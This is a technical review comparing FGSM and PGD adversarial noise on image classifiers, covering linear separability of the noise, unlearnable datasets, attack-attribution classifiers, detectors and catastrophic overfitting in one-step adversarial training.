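At T = 1, the cosine between the errors of the two photographs is 0.58, because one error points towards "dog" and the other towards "deer". At T = 10, the cosine is above 0.99, and the errors are almost as uniform as in an untrained network.

Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 10 when computing the noise for the ResNet-18 trained at the higher learning rate, without changing the network or its training. Separability improved, so part of the decline came from the network's confidence.

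A linear rule can read the label perfectly from a trained network's errors at any temperature, because the true class always has the only negative entry. Their description of these errors as "less separable" is therefore slightly misleading. The errors within a class do become more varied, however. The Jacobian J also varies between images, and when it maps these errors back to the pixels, a single linear rule may no longer work for all of them.

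### Five, ten and a hundred steps

For their central comparison, Zhang and colleagues used two fully trained networks, one with standard training and one adversarially trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255. They attacked both with 5, 10 and 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 and fitted linear models to the noise. They concluded that the number of steps "does not affect the linear separability much". The noise was easier to fit than the images in every case. Noise from the adversarially trained network was substantially more separable than noise from the standard network.

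The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't state them, so it doesn't quantify "much". The closest published figure comes from Yu and colleagues, who probed noise from a 250-step PGD attack on a standard ResNet-18. A linear model reached 91.5% training accuracy on this noise, and a two-layer network with 30 hidden units reached 99.9%. They had scaled every noise vector to the same length, so the probe couldn't use size to tell classes apart. When they replaced the network's ReLU units with tanh, a smooth function, the linear model reached 92.7%, so separability doesn't depend on the ReLU, even though the theorems assume it.

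The last-layer error may explain why extra steps make so little difference. Once PGD has made the network confidently wrong, the error is close to −1 for the true class and +1 for one wrong class. If the network now classifies one cat image as a dog and another as a deer, their errors have a cosine of about 0.5. For the confident network in the example above, the cosine was 0.58 at the first step, so the errors in later steps are almost as similar across images as those in the first. The errors are much larger by then, but the sign function discards their size.

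If this explanation is right, the first step on a less confident network would use nearly uniform errors and later steps would not, so one-step noise should be easier to sort by class than multi-step noise. Zhang and colleagues could have missed such a drop in separability because their comparison starts at five steps. Their one-step results come from separate experiments, and the paper doesn't compare one-step and multi-step noise from the same network.

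Linear classifiers could reach similar accuracy at each step count even if the noise encoded the label differently. Testing for this would require fitting a classifier to 5-step noise and applying it, unchanged, to 100-step noise.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gap between the two networks arises because adversarial training leaves larger losses, and so larger errors at the last layer, which has an effect like raising the temperature. This fits the arithmetic above, but adversarial training with several steps also makes the loss more nearly linear around each image, which could make gradients within a class more alike. Adjusting the temperature until both networks were equally confident would help to separate the two explanations.

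### Could the probe be memorising?

The step-count comparison reports only training accuracy, and a linear model with 30,720 weights can memorise some of its training data. Memorising can't explain much of the CIFAR-10 result, though. A least-squares linear model trained on 50,000 random noises with shuffled labels would get about 28% of them right, well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below the reported 91.5%.

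The results differed on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues reported that linear models reached 100% training accuracy on its noise for both standard and adversarial training. They also found that linear models fitted CIFAR-100 images better than CIFAR-10 images, although CIFAR-100 is the harder dataset. They suggested that this might be because the CIFAR-100 model is larger, since 100 classes need ten times as many weights. The published version omits the CIFAR-100 result.

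Counting the data points supports their suspicion. A linear rule can usually separate two arbitrary groups of random points if there are fewer than two points per dimension, or 6,144 points for images of this size. Any two CIFAR-10 classes have 10,000 training images between them, too many for the probe to fit shuffled labels perfectly, but two CIFAR-100 classes have only 1,000. For 100 equal classes at once, a linear rule can fit random points perfectly up to at least about 19 points per dimension, and CIFAR-100 has about 16. A linear probe might therefore reach 100% on CIFAR-100 noise even if the labels were unrelated to the noise. But real noise is less spread out than random points, and 50 optimiser steps may not be enough to find a perfect fit, so only a run with shuffled labels could show whether this happens.

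Accuracy on unseen images would rule out memorisation more directly. Zhang and colleagues report it for one-step noise at both learning rates. For multi-step noise, they report it only in an experiment that follows a network through adversarial training and uses the same attack to make the noise. There, the linear classifier still worked on unseen images, though less well than in the experiments closer to the theory's setting.

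A more decisive experiment would test one step alongside the other step counts, using the same networks, temperature and starting points for all of them. It would report accuracy on new images, add a run with shuffled labels, and repeat everything on several separately trained networks to show how much the results vary by chance.

### Noise that makes data unlearnable

Researchers first noticed separability in work on unlearnable datasets, which are one way to keep others from training networks on published images. The owner adds faint noise to every image, so that a network trained on the set does badly on clean images.

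Adversarial noise raises a trained network's loss, whereas error-minimising noise lowers it, leaving the network little to learn. Yu and colleagues probed four kinds of noise and found that a linear model could fit each with over 90% accuracy. They argued that the noise acts as a shortcut, so a network trained on the images learns the simple pattern in the noise and neglects the objects.

To test this, Yu and colleagues made separable noise without attacking any network. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, with one corner per class, and spread each coordinate over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise classified 13.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.7% after normal training. They concluded that linear separability is enough to make data unlearnable. But in their control experiment, which used noise from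 the same separable points without the patches, networks trained with random cropping and flipping kept a high test accuracy, so the pattern also has to survive those changes to the image.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, showed that noise can also make a dataset unlearnable without being linearly separable. Their counterexample was autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule computes each pixel's value from its neighbours. A linear model fitted this noise with only 39.6% accuracy, compared with 53.9% on clean images.

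More recently, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, fitted linear models to the altered images instead of the noise. Someone who downloads a protected dataset has only those images and can't subtract the originals. The training accuracies of the linear models in all three papers, on CIFAR-10, were:

| Type of noise | Noise alone, Yu and colleagues | Noise alone, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Image plus noise, Hapuarachchi and Xiong |
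|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 49.9% | 53.9% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial | 91.5% untargeted, 100% targeted | 100% (targeted) | 76.1% |
| Error-minimising | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Autoregressive | not tested | 39.6% | 48.8% |

The image obscures part of the pattern in adversarial noise but almost none of the pattern in error-minimising noise. Probe accuracy on the attacked images is still 76.1%, far above the 48.0% for clean images. The theorems do not guarantee such a result for attacked images in a dataset as large as CIFAR-10. The results for clean images also differ by almost six percentage points between papers, which is a reason not to compare small differences in probe accuracy across papers.

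### More steps can change what a network learns

The number of steps seems to matter when adversarial noise serves as training data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) compares PGD noise made with 50, 100 and 250 steps, all at ε = 8/255. ResNet-18 networks trained on the resulting images classified 16.5%, 9.9% and 6.3% of clean images correctly. Accuracy also fell with more steps in four other network designs. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that earlier work found 20-step PGD noise doesn't make data unlearnable.

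However, *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that adding steps to PGD, or to a related attack with momentum, did not make the noise more effective. The paper measures this by peak test accuracy, the highest test accuracy the network reaches at any point in training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw accuracy peak early and then collapse on some unlearnable datasets. The result is therefore compatible with the opposing evidence if extra steps lower the accuracy at the end of training without lowering the early peak.

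A network that had learned nothing useful would score about 10% by guessing, so the one that scored 6.3% must have learned real features of the classes and attached them to the wrong labels. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found more direct evidence of this. They replaced the last layer of a network trained on images with targeted adversarial noise, then trained only the new layer on 5,000 clean images. The network's test accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 36.0% when they did the same with an untrained network.

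A test of linear separability does not detect this kind of content. Liu and colleagues used only a linear classifier, and less than a minute of computing time, to make noise designed as an easy linear clue to the label. The noise needed no features from a deep network, yet training a ResNet-18 on images with it reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.1% to 12.8%. Both kinds of noise spoil the training data and are easy for a linear model to sort, but a network learns different things from them.

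### Training on noise with new labels

Other experiments have tested whether the class information in adversarial noise helps a network recognise clean images. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, and Park, Wei and colleagues repeated it in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021). For each image, they picked a target class at random, used PGD to push the image towards that class, and relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog with noise that pushed it towards "bird" became a training example of a bird. They then trained a new network on these examples and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

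Because the target is random, the original picture contains no information about the new label, and only the noise can connect the two. This avoids the ambiguity in Zhang and colleagues' targeted experiment, where the true class determined the target.

Park and colleagues used ten groups of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The new network classified 74.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.7% for a network trained normally. Nearly all of its training labels would have looked wrong to a person, so the noise must have contained features that also occur in real pictures of the target classes. But the noise can also slightly change features that people would recognise, such as shape or colour, and the network may have learned partly from those.

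Later theory explains how such learning is possible in the simple case of a network with one hidden layer trained on mutually perpendicular images. Training builds the network's weights partly out of the training images, and the attack computes its noise from those weights, so the noise is a weighted sum of training images even if it looks meaningless.

Park and colleagues also tested universal noise, a single pattern meant to push many different images towards the same class. Training on it gave only 23.2% accuracy. In a separate series, they varied how many images shared a pattern, and accuracy fell from 74.5% with one image per pattern to 57.1% with two, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. A linear probe should very easily sort patterns that are each repeated over many images, but a network learns much less from them about real objects. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how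 much useful class information the noise contains.

These experiments always used ten PGD steps to generate the individual noise, with a step size of one third of the budget, so they don't show whether a network would learn as much from one-step noise.

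## Measured differences in shape, and whether the attack can be identified from its noise

The number of steps can change how the noise looks, even if it hardly changes how well a linear classifier sorts the noise by class. Size is the easiest property to compare. Almost every FGSM noise value is +ε or −ε, so the noise's Euclidean length on CIFAR-10 is close to ε√3072, which is 1.74 at ε = 8/255 (on the 0-to-1 scale). The length of PGD noise depends on how many values are at ±ε after the last step.

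### How much of the budget PGD uses

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted the noise values at ±ε after each of seven PGD steps. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 from a random start, using the step size that made the attack strongest.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values at ±ε | 31.7% | 52.5% | 74.5% | 78.1% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
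| Robust accuracy | 65.5% | 52.8% | 46.7% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 43.4% | 43.2% |

On this network, seven-step noise is only slightly shorter than FGSM noise. Because 86.9% of the values in the final noise are at the limit, its length must be at least √0.869, or 93%, of the maximum. If the other values are spread evenly between the limits, its length is about 96% of the maximum, or 1.66 compared with 1.74 for FGSM.

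The 31.7% after the first step comes from an attack that began at a random point, so it does not apply to FGSM. From a uniform random start, a step of size α moves a fraction α/(2ε) of the values to the limit. For the one-step attack that Wong and colleagues recommend, with α = 1.25ε, that fraction is 62.5%. This noise has fewer values at the limit than Yang and colleagues' seven-step noise and is also shorter, at 89% of the maximum length. A high share of values at ±ε is therefore a sign of plain FGSM, but not of one-step attacks in general.

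PGD noise can come even closer to FGSM's shape. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD until it converged on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and most of the noise values ended at the limits. They saw similar results on ImageNet. They attribute this to PGD's linear approximation at each step, since a linear function on a cube always has a maximum at a corner.

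They also searched only the corners, where every value is +ε or −ε. On 100 images this search reached a slightly higher loss than PGD did, so a strong attack doesn't need the values in between. FGSM noise is also at a corner, but often not a good one, because some of its signs are wrong. *ZeroGrad* (2021), a paper on fast adversarial training, compared the signs of FGSM and PGD-10 noise on a network trained with FGSM. The signs differed for 17.58% of values one epoch before catastrophic overfitting and for 48.53% one epoch after it, which is about the rate expected for two unrelated patterns.

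A larger share of values at the limit also doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Yang and colleagues designed a variant that adds up raw gradients, without the sign function, and clips only the copy of the noise that it applies to the image. After seven steps, 70.6% of the noise values were at the limit, a smaller share than for PGD, but the variant reduced robust accuracy slightly further, to 42.9%. The share seems to depend heavily on the update rule.

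The share of values at the limit probably depends on the network as well. Yang and colleagues and Moon and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, whose loss tends to be more nearly linear, so fewer slopes should change sign during the attack. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 successful attacks by AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 and found 70.43% of values at the limit on CIFAR-10 and 42.23% on ImageNet. Noise with these shares must have at least 84% and 65% of the greatest possible length, respectively. AutoAttack also includes methods that aren't variants of PGD, so the figures don't describe PGD alone, but they show that successful noise can leave much of the budget unused.

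### Spatial frequency

Two noises of the same length can still look different if one varies more rapidly from pixel to pixel. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* measures this variation with the "gradient energy" of an image, which is the sum of the squared changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, divided by the sum of the squared pixel values. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness, not the slope of the loss.

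The test used one photograph of peppers and SqueezeNet, a small classifier, with ε = 16/255. PGD took 20 steps of 2/255 without a random start. FGSM raised the measure to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean-image value, and PGD to between 1.9 and 2.2 times, depending on the formula for the brightness changes. Both attacks changed the predicted class, FGSM to "doormat" and PGD to "maraca", but PGD was stronger because the network gave its wrong class a probability close to 1. A smooth wave with the same maximum amplitude left the measure within 1% of its clean-image value, so the measure responds to fine detail and not just to amplitude.

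The paper attributes the gap between the attacks to PGD using less than the full budget. With the simplest formula, gradient energy was 0.0229 for the clean image, 0.0937 after FGSM and 0.0445 after PGD, so PGD added about 30% as much as FGSM did. Gradient energy grows with the square of the noise's length. If both noises had the same mix of frequencies, a rough estimate is that the PGD noise would be about 55% as long as the FGSM noise.

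That is possible, because if every slope changed sign at random from step to step, 20 steps of 2 would move a typical value about 2√20, or 8.9, from its start, which is 56% of the budget of 16. However, Yang and colleagues' figures imply a much higher percentage for their network, at least 93%. If the PGD noise was longer than 55%, it must also have been smoother, or its colour channels must have partly cancelled when the detector converted the image to greyscale. The paper gives no lengths, so we can't tell which of these explanations is correct.

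Neither attack had a random start, so anyone can reproduce the result exactly for this photograph and network. A single photograph can't show how often FGSM noise has more fine detail than PGD noise, or give a false-alarm rate for the detector. A clean photograph of grass might have more gradient energy than an attacked photograph of a smooth wall.

Some indirect evidence comes from a larger set of images. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) trained a network to sort ImageNet pictures into originals, FGSM-attacked images and PGD-attacked images. Its mean average precision was 0.919 on the unfiltered images, where 1 is perfect. Applying a filter that compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, which keeps mainly fine detail, raised this to 0.961. Fine detail therefore helps to distinguish the attacks,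 though we can't tell from the score which attack produces more of it.

### How many patterns make up the noise

One colour channel of a noise is a grid of numbers, or matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The rank is the smallest number of patterns needed. The singular values give the strength of each pattern, and the sum of their squares is the channel's total energy. If a few patterns hold nearly all the energy, the noise is approximately low-rank.

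*DUNE* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from face-swapping software, estimated the rank of 100-step PGD noise in channels of 256 by 256 pixels. The median was 11 out of a possible 256, but the patterns counted in the rank held only 27% to 28% of the noise's energy. The top 11 patterns of a matrix of independent random numbers would hold about 15%, so PGD noise is more concentrated than random noise. However, the attack targeted face recognisers, which may respond to different features from those that classifiers use.

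In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) attacked image classifiers using PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the noise. On average over 5,000 attacked images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PGD mainly changed only part of each image's range of singular values. They took this as a sign that the noise is approximately low-rank. This inference is weak, because even random noise changes an image's small singular values by a large proportion.

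Their attack experiments are better evidence. Ordinary PGD reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 1.8%. An attack of the same length, limited to 10% of the full rank (about three patterns per channel), reduced it to 8.0%, and one limited to 50% reduced it to 1.7%. Cutting finished PGD noise down to the same rank worked about as well as searching for low-rank noise from the start. A few patterns can therefore cause most of the accuracy loss, even if the complete noise contains many more.

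*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) also argues for low rank, partly by rebuilding adversarial noise from the top 20% of its singular values. But the top 20% would hold about 54% of the energy even in a large matrix of random numbers.

None of these measurements compares PGD with FGSM. Savostianova and colleagues used the gradient's actual values, and *DUNE* describes its steps as normalised gradient steps, so neither result carries over directly to attacks that use only the gradient's signs. Taking signs can raise the rank sharply, because a smooth sum of two patterns may become a jagged arrangement of +ε and −ε that takes many patterns to reproduce. FGSM noise could well have a higher rank than PGD noise for this reason alone. Rank within one image also doesn't measure class separability.

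### Classifiers that name the attack

Differences in shape give a classifier something to work with. Nicholson and Emanuele provide the most direct test on FGSM and PGD. They attacked a ResNet50 with five methods, using pictures from ten ImageNet classes:

- FGSM
- PGD with a limit on each value
- PGD with a limit on Euclidean length
- Square, which changes square patches at random and needs only the network's outputs
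- a visible patch that works on many images

The first four attacks had four budgets each. For FGSM and the first kind of PGD, these were 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. With the patch, this made 17 classes. PGD took 250 steps, each one hundredth of the budget. Nicholson and Emanuele kept only successful attacks and trained a second ResNet50 to identify the attack and its budget. They tested it on different pictures, in four runs for each type of input.

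| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The noise itself | 99.4% |
| Noise estimated with JPEG compression, quality 75 | 85.05% |
| Noise estimated with JPEG compression, quality 25 | 84.49% |
| Noise estimated with compressed sensing | 55.39% |
| The attacked image | 54.84% |

Guessing would score about 6%. The JPEG estimates come from compressing the attacked image, which removes much of the fine noise, and subtracting the result from the attacked image. Scores varied widely between runs on the attacked images, with a standard deviation of 15.62 percentage points, compared with 0.15 on the noise alone.

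The paper shows the confusion between individual attacks as shaded squares, without numbers, but the overall accuracy limits how common it could be. At 99.4%, the classifier made roughly 314 errors on 52,283 test noises. Each class had at least 2,400 test noises, so the eight FGSM and PGD classes with a limit on each value had at least 19,200. Even if every error were a confusion between those two attacks, fewer than 2% of their noises would be misclassified. The classifiers were less accurate on smaller budgets, especially for PGD with a Euclidean limit. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more small budgets for that attack, accuracy fell to 97.18% on the noise and to 72.11% on the JPEG estimates.

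Earlier studies agree that an attack is much easier to identify from its noise than from the attacked image. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, a classifier recognised 73.5% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 from the attacked image and 99.9% when it also received the noise. The study pooled attacks on four network designs at three budgets, so the marks of PGD aren't specific to one network. It did not include FGSM. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) included FGSM but not PGD. Its classifier recognised 77% to 99% of FGSM-attacked CIFAR-10 images among three kinds of attack.

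### What the classifier could be reading

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that FGSM and PGD exploit different weaknesses in the attacked network, because a simple rule could accomplish much of Nicholson and Emanuele's task. For any attack that limits the change to each value, the largest change normally equals ε. If nearly all the changes have that size, the attack was FGSM or Square, and Square can be recognized by the visible blocks in its noise. If many changes are smaller, the attack was PGD.

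If 13.1% of values are below the limit, as after Yang and colleagues' seventh step, the noise for a CIFAR-10 image has about 400 such values. FGSM noise would have almost none, unless the image contained large areas of pure black or white.

The step size also limits the values the noise can take. With steps of 2/255, a budget of 8/255 and no random start, PGD-10 can produce only nine values, the even multiples of 1/255 from −8/255 to +8/255. Nicholson and Emanuele's much smaller steps can produce changes such as 0.37ε, which plain FGSM never does. Saving the images with whole-number pixel values would erase some of these differences. At ε = 1/255, FGSM and PGD noise would then both contain only −1, 0 and +1, although PGD would probably leave more zeros. Nicholson and Emanuele report no test of rounding.

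They did check two other possible shortcuts, image quality and the wrong label that each attack produced. For image quality, they plotted the mean squared error of each attacked image against a measure of visual similarity and saw no obvious clusters by attack, though they said this didn't rule the explanation out. For FGSM, the mean squared error should be very close to ε², so its four budgets should give four distinct values, each four times the one before. The plot is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier didn't rely on the size of the noise. As for the wrong labels, PGD and Square mostly turned a given class into the same wrong classes, so the classifier could not easily have used those labels to tell the two attacks apart.

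Dotter and colleagues also worried that their classifier might be relying only on the amount of noise. They tested this by grouping the images by noise size, but the attacks were spread too unevenly across the groups to allow a conclusion. The classifier's failures are also hard to interpret. On handwritten digits, it scored 32% at telling three FGSM budgets apart, where guessing gives 33%. The budget should be plainly visible as the brightness of specks on the black background, so the training may have failed.

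Goebel and colleagues' experiment separates the attack from the attacked network better. They made FGSM and PGD noise against both ResNet50 and VGG16 and trained classifiers to name the attack, its settings and the network. One classifier saw the attacked image directly. Another saw only a table of how often each pair of pixel values occurred side by side, which removes all information about where in the picture the noise lies. The results for FGSM-attacked images were:

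| Network and step size | Image: called PGD | Image: FGSM, wrong network | Pair counts: called PGD | Pair counts: FGSM, wrong network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 1/255 | 0.9% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| ResNet50, 3/255 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| VGG16, 1/255 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 74.8% |
| VGG16, 3/255 | 8.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 37.9% |

The classifier that used pair counts often misidentified the network but almost never confused the attacks. Goebel and colleagues report that it labelled PGD-attacked images as FGSM at a rate of 0.000. So a classifier can recognise the attack from the statistics of pixel values even when it can't reliably identify the network. The direct classifier usually identified the network correctly, so the images also carry information about the network.

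The size of the noise may explain some of this success. Goebel and colleagues list step sizes and step counts but no common limit on the total change. Eight PGD steps of 1/255 could change a pixel value by up to 8/255, whereas their FGSM noise never exceeded 3/255. The direct classifier's highest rate of confusing one attack with the other was for VGG16, where it labeled 8.7% of the images attacked with FGSM at 3/255 as PGD with eight steps of 1/255, the mildest PGD setting.

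They were less successful at estimating the number of steps. When they trained on 8 and 16 steps, the direct classifier distinguished those two counts almost perfectly. They then had each method estimate the count for images made with 8, 12 or 16 steps, some with step sizes absent from training. The lowest root-mean-square error was 3.42 steps, which is worse than the 3.27 that always answering "12" would have given if the three counts were equally common. They estimated PGD's step size better, with errors of 0.54 to 0.68, compared with 0.82 for always answering "2". The step size thus seems to leave a trace that generalizes better than that of the number of steps.

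To test whether the attacks differ in more than length, step size and the share of values at the limit, a researcher could keep only the signs of both noises and set every value to +ε or −ε. Those three properties would then be the same for both, so any remaining success in telling the attacks apart would have to come from the arrangement of the signs. Testing on noise made for networks not used in training would show whether the difference in arrangement generalizes.

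The *PRAT* dataset (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) would suit such a test. It has more than 180,000 attacked ImageNet images, made with 13 attacks against three networks. The attacks include FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method. Those that limit the change to each value have budgets from 1 to 16, so the budget alone doesn't identify the attack. If a classifier could distinguish PGD from the basic iterative method, it would probably be relying on PGD's random start.

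### Whether a detector for one attack catches the other

A detector only has to tell attacked images from clean ones, which is simpler than naming the attack. FGSM and PGD noise could be easy to tell apart and still share the feature that a detector uses.

Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, built detectors from activity inside the attacked network. Each detector combined 20 averages over small groups of hidden units. One version learned only from clean images and flagged departures from their normal activity. On the image classifier Inception V3, it caught 94.0% of attacks by an iterated form of FGSM and 97.4% of PGD attacks, with false alarms on 1% of clean images. Both attacks must therefore disturb the network's activity in a detectable way. Both take several steps, so the result doesn't cover one-step noise.

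The pepper photograph gives a small example of how a detector tuned on multi-step noise might catch one-step noise, but not the reverse. A detector tuned only on FGSM might set its threshold at 0.0583, halfway between the gradient energy of the clean image (0.0229) and that of the FGSM image (0.0937). The PGD image, at 0.0445, would then pass as clean. A threshold halfway between the clean and PGD images, at 0.0337, would catch both attacks.

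## Training on one-step noise: when the two attacks stop agreeing

FGSM and PGD noise can agree closely on one network and hardly at all on another, but the cause is hard to isolate because two networks usually differ in several ways. Catastrophic overfitting allows a cleaner comparison within one network. During adversarial training with FGSM, the two attacks can go from largely agreeing to producing almost unrelated noise within a single epoch. The architecture, images and attacks stay the same, so the change must come from the weights.

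### How one-step training collapses

Wong and colleagues named the problem while working out why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. During plain FGSM training, robust accuracy rose to a reasonable level, then dropped to zero over a couple of epochs. The resulting network classified 85.2% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Stopping training just before the drop kept robust accuracy at 38.9%, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

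Ordinary overfitting is a gap in accuracy between training images and new images. In catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to zero on both, while FGSM accuracy rises. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) therefore defines the problem as overfitting to the weaker attack, FGSM.

Wong and colleagues prevented the collapse by using a random start. Robust accuracy was 44.0% with a step of 8/255 and 46.1% with a step of 10/255, but the collapse returned with a step of 16/255. A step that long pushes every value to the limit from any starting point, so they concluded that the training noise must include values below the limit. They also found that PGD noise made against trained networks that had not collapsed had most of its values near the limit. In noise made against collapsed networks, more values lay between zero and the limit,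 as if these networks resisted only full-sized changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD-10 noise with every value moved to −ε or +ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Full-sized noise therefore works well for training if its signs come from a multi-step attack.

### The loss stops being locally linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a different cause: the loss stops being linear within the budget, so FGSM no longer finds harmful noise. They measured linearity by gradient alignment, which compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget:

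alignment = average of cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

The alignment is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 if the gradients at nearby points are unrelated. In their FGSM run at ε = 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| FGSM accuracy | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| PGD accuracy | 40.1% | 0.0% |

The cosine between FGSM and PGD noise dropped at the same time. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, which fits the 2γ bound for a nearly linear loss. The sign counts in *ZeroGrad* also imply a drop in cosine, from about 0.65 before the collapse to 0.03 afterwards, if every noise value is at the limit.

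The loss is nearly linear at the start of training. A ResNet-18 with random initial weights had an alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prove that a very wide single-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 for any budget. FGSM therefore works well at first and can fail only later in training.

To see how this happens, they trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four small filters at ε = 10/255. It collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and so responds to fine detail. On most patches of a clean image its output was slightly negative, so the ReLU set it to zero, but faint noise could push it above zero. For a network with one filter and equal output weights, their formula for the alignment at an image reduces to

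(patches active both times) / √(patches active without noise × patches active with noise)

Suppose that out of 100 patches, 4 activate the filter without noise, 50 activate it with noise, and 2 activate it in both cases. The alignment is then 2/√200, or 0.14. In the actual network, setting the Laplace-like filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

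Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured accuracy under FGSM noise scaled to different fractions of its full length. Before the collapse, longer noise lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length (1.6/255 for their budget of 8/255) and rose again as the noise got longer. The full step passes over a region where the classifier makes errors and ends where it is right, much like the overshoot in the two-variable example. PGD can stop inside that region, which would explain why Wong and colleagues saw more PGD values short of the limit.

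The overshoot seems to result from the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed one run from just before the collapse and tested the network batch by batch. PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero between batches 140 and 392. By batch 392, FGSM noise of every length had about the same, weakened effect. Shorter noise became more harmful than longer noise only after that.

A network can also collapse without any overshoot. In another experiment, a network was trained with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves just past it. PGD-10 accuracy fell more slowly, between about epoch 36 and epoch 65. Longer noise still did more damage, but the attack now produced noise that was too short.

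### The collapse at 100-batch intervals

The collapse happens too fast to track by epoch, so Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 in three runs. Across one interval of 100 batches, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD-10 direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, so anyone watching only clean accuracy would have thought training was going well.

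The cosine of 0.82 also limits how much separate PGD runs can differ. If two PGD noises for the same image each have a cosine of 0.82 with its FGSM noise, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.34. That is more agreement than Mądry and colleagues saw between their PGD runs, which were nearly perpendicular. No such bound applies after the collapse. PGD runs on the collapsed network might differ from one another as much as they differ from FGSM, so the cosine of 0.00 doesn't by itself show that PGD has one consistent direction that FGSM misses.

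Pan then recorded runs at finer intervals. Robustness fell over just 75 batches, but the cosine had already declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. This decline was the only early warning Pan found, and it did not show up in measurements taken once per epoch.

The coarser run doesn't quite fit this timeline. Its last healthy checkpoint came at most 100 batches before the loss of robustness, when the cosine should already have been well below 0.82. Pan smoothed the finer curves, which can spread a sudden fall over more batches. Adding measurements also changes the random numbers used in training, so the runs were not identical. The warning may therefore be shorter than 200 batches in some runs.

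Individual images lose their robustness at different times. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of the initially robust ones failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures started with a smaller margin between the score for the correct class and the next-highest score, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the rest. The order of failure was similar in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

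A high cosine doesn't guarantee robustness. One collapsed run of a different one-step method still had a cosine of 0.854 and a PGD-10 accuracy of 59.2% on the validation images at the end of training, but its accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD was 25.6%. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation distribution. But the two accuracies come from different attacks as well as different images, so ten steps may have been too few. The FGSM and PGD-10 noise would then have pointed in similar directions while doing little harm.

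### Weights that drift while the training loss stays flat

The loss of linearity explains why FGSM stops working, but not why training moves the weights to a region where this happens or fails to bring them back. Pan's explanation is that the training loss hardly changes as the weights move there.

The evidence comes from comparing the current weights w with a running average w̄. After every batch, the average becomes 0.9995 times its old value plus 0.0005 times the current weights. Pan took 12 pairs of current and averaged weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and tested networks on the straight line between them:

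w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

Along each line, the network's weights move from the averaged ones at α = 0 to the current ones at α = 1. Pan recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line. On the six lines taken after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value, and most of that fall began at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8.

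If the training loss is almost flat along a direction, random variation between batches can move the weights that way and training will hardly move them back. Pan therefore describes the collapse as a drift that does not show up in the training loss.

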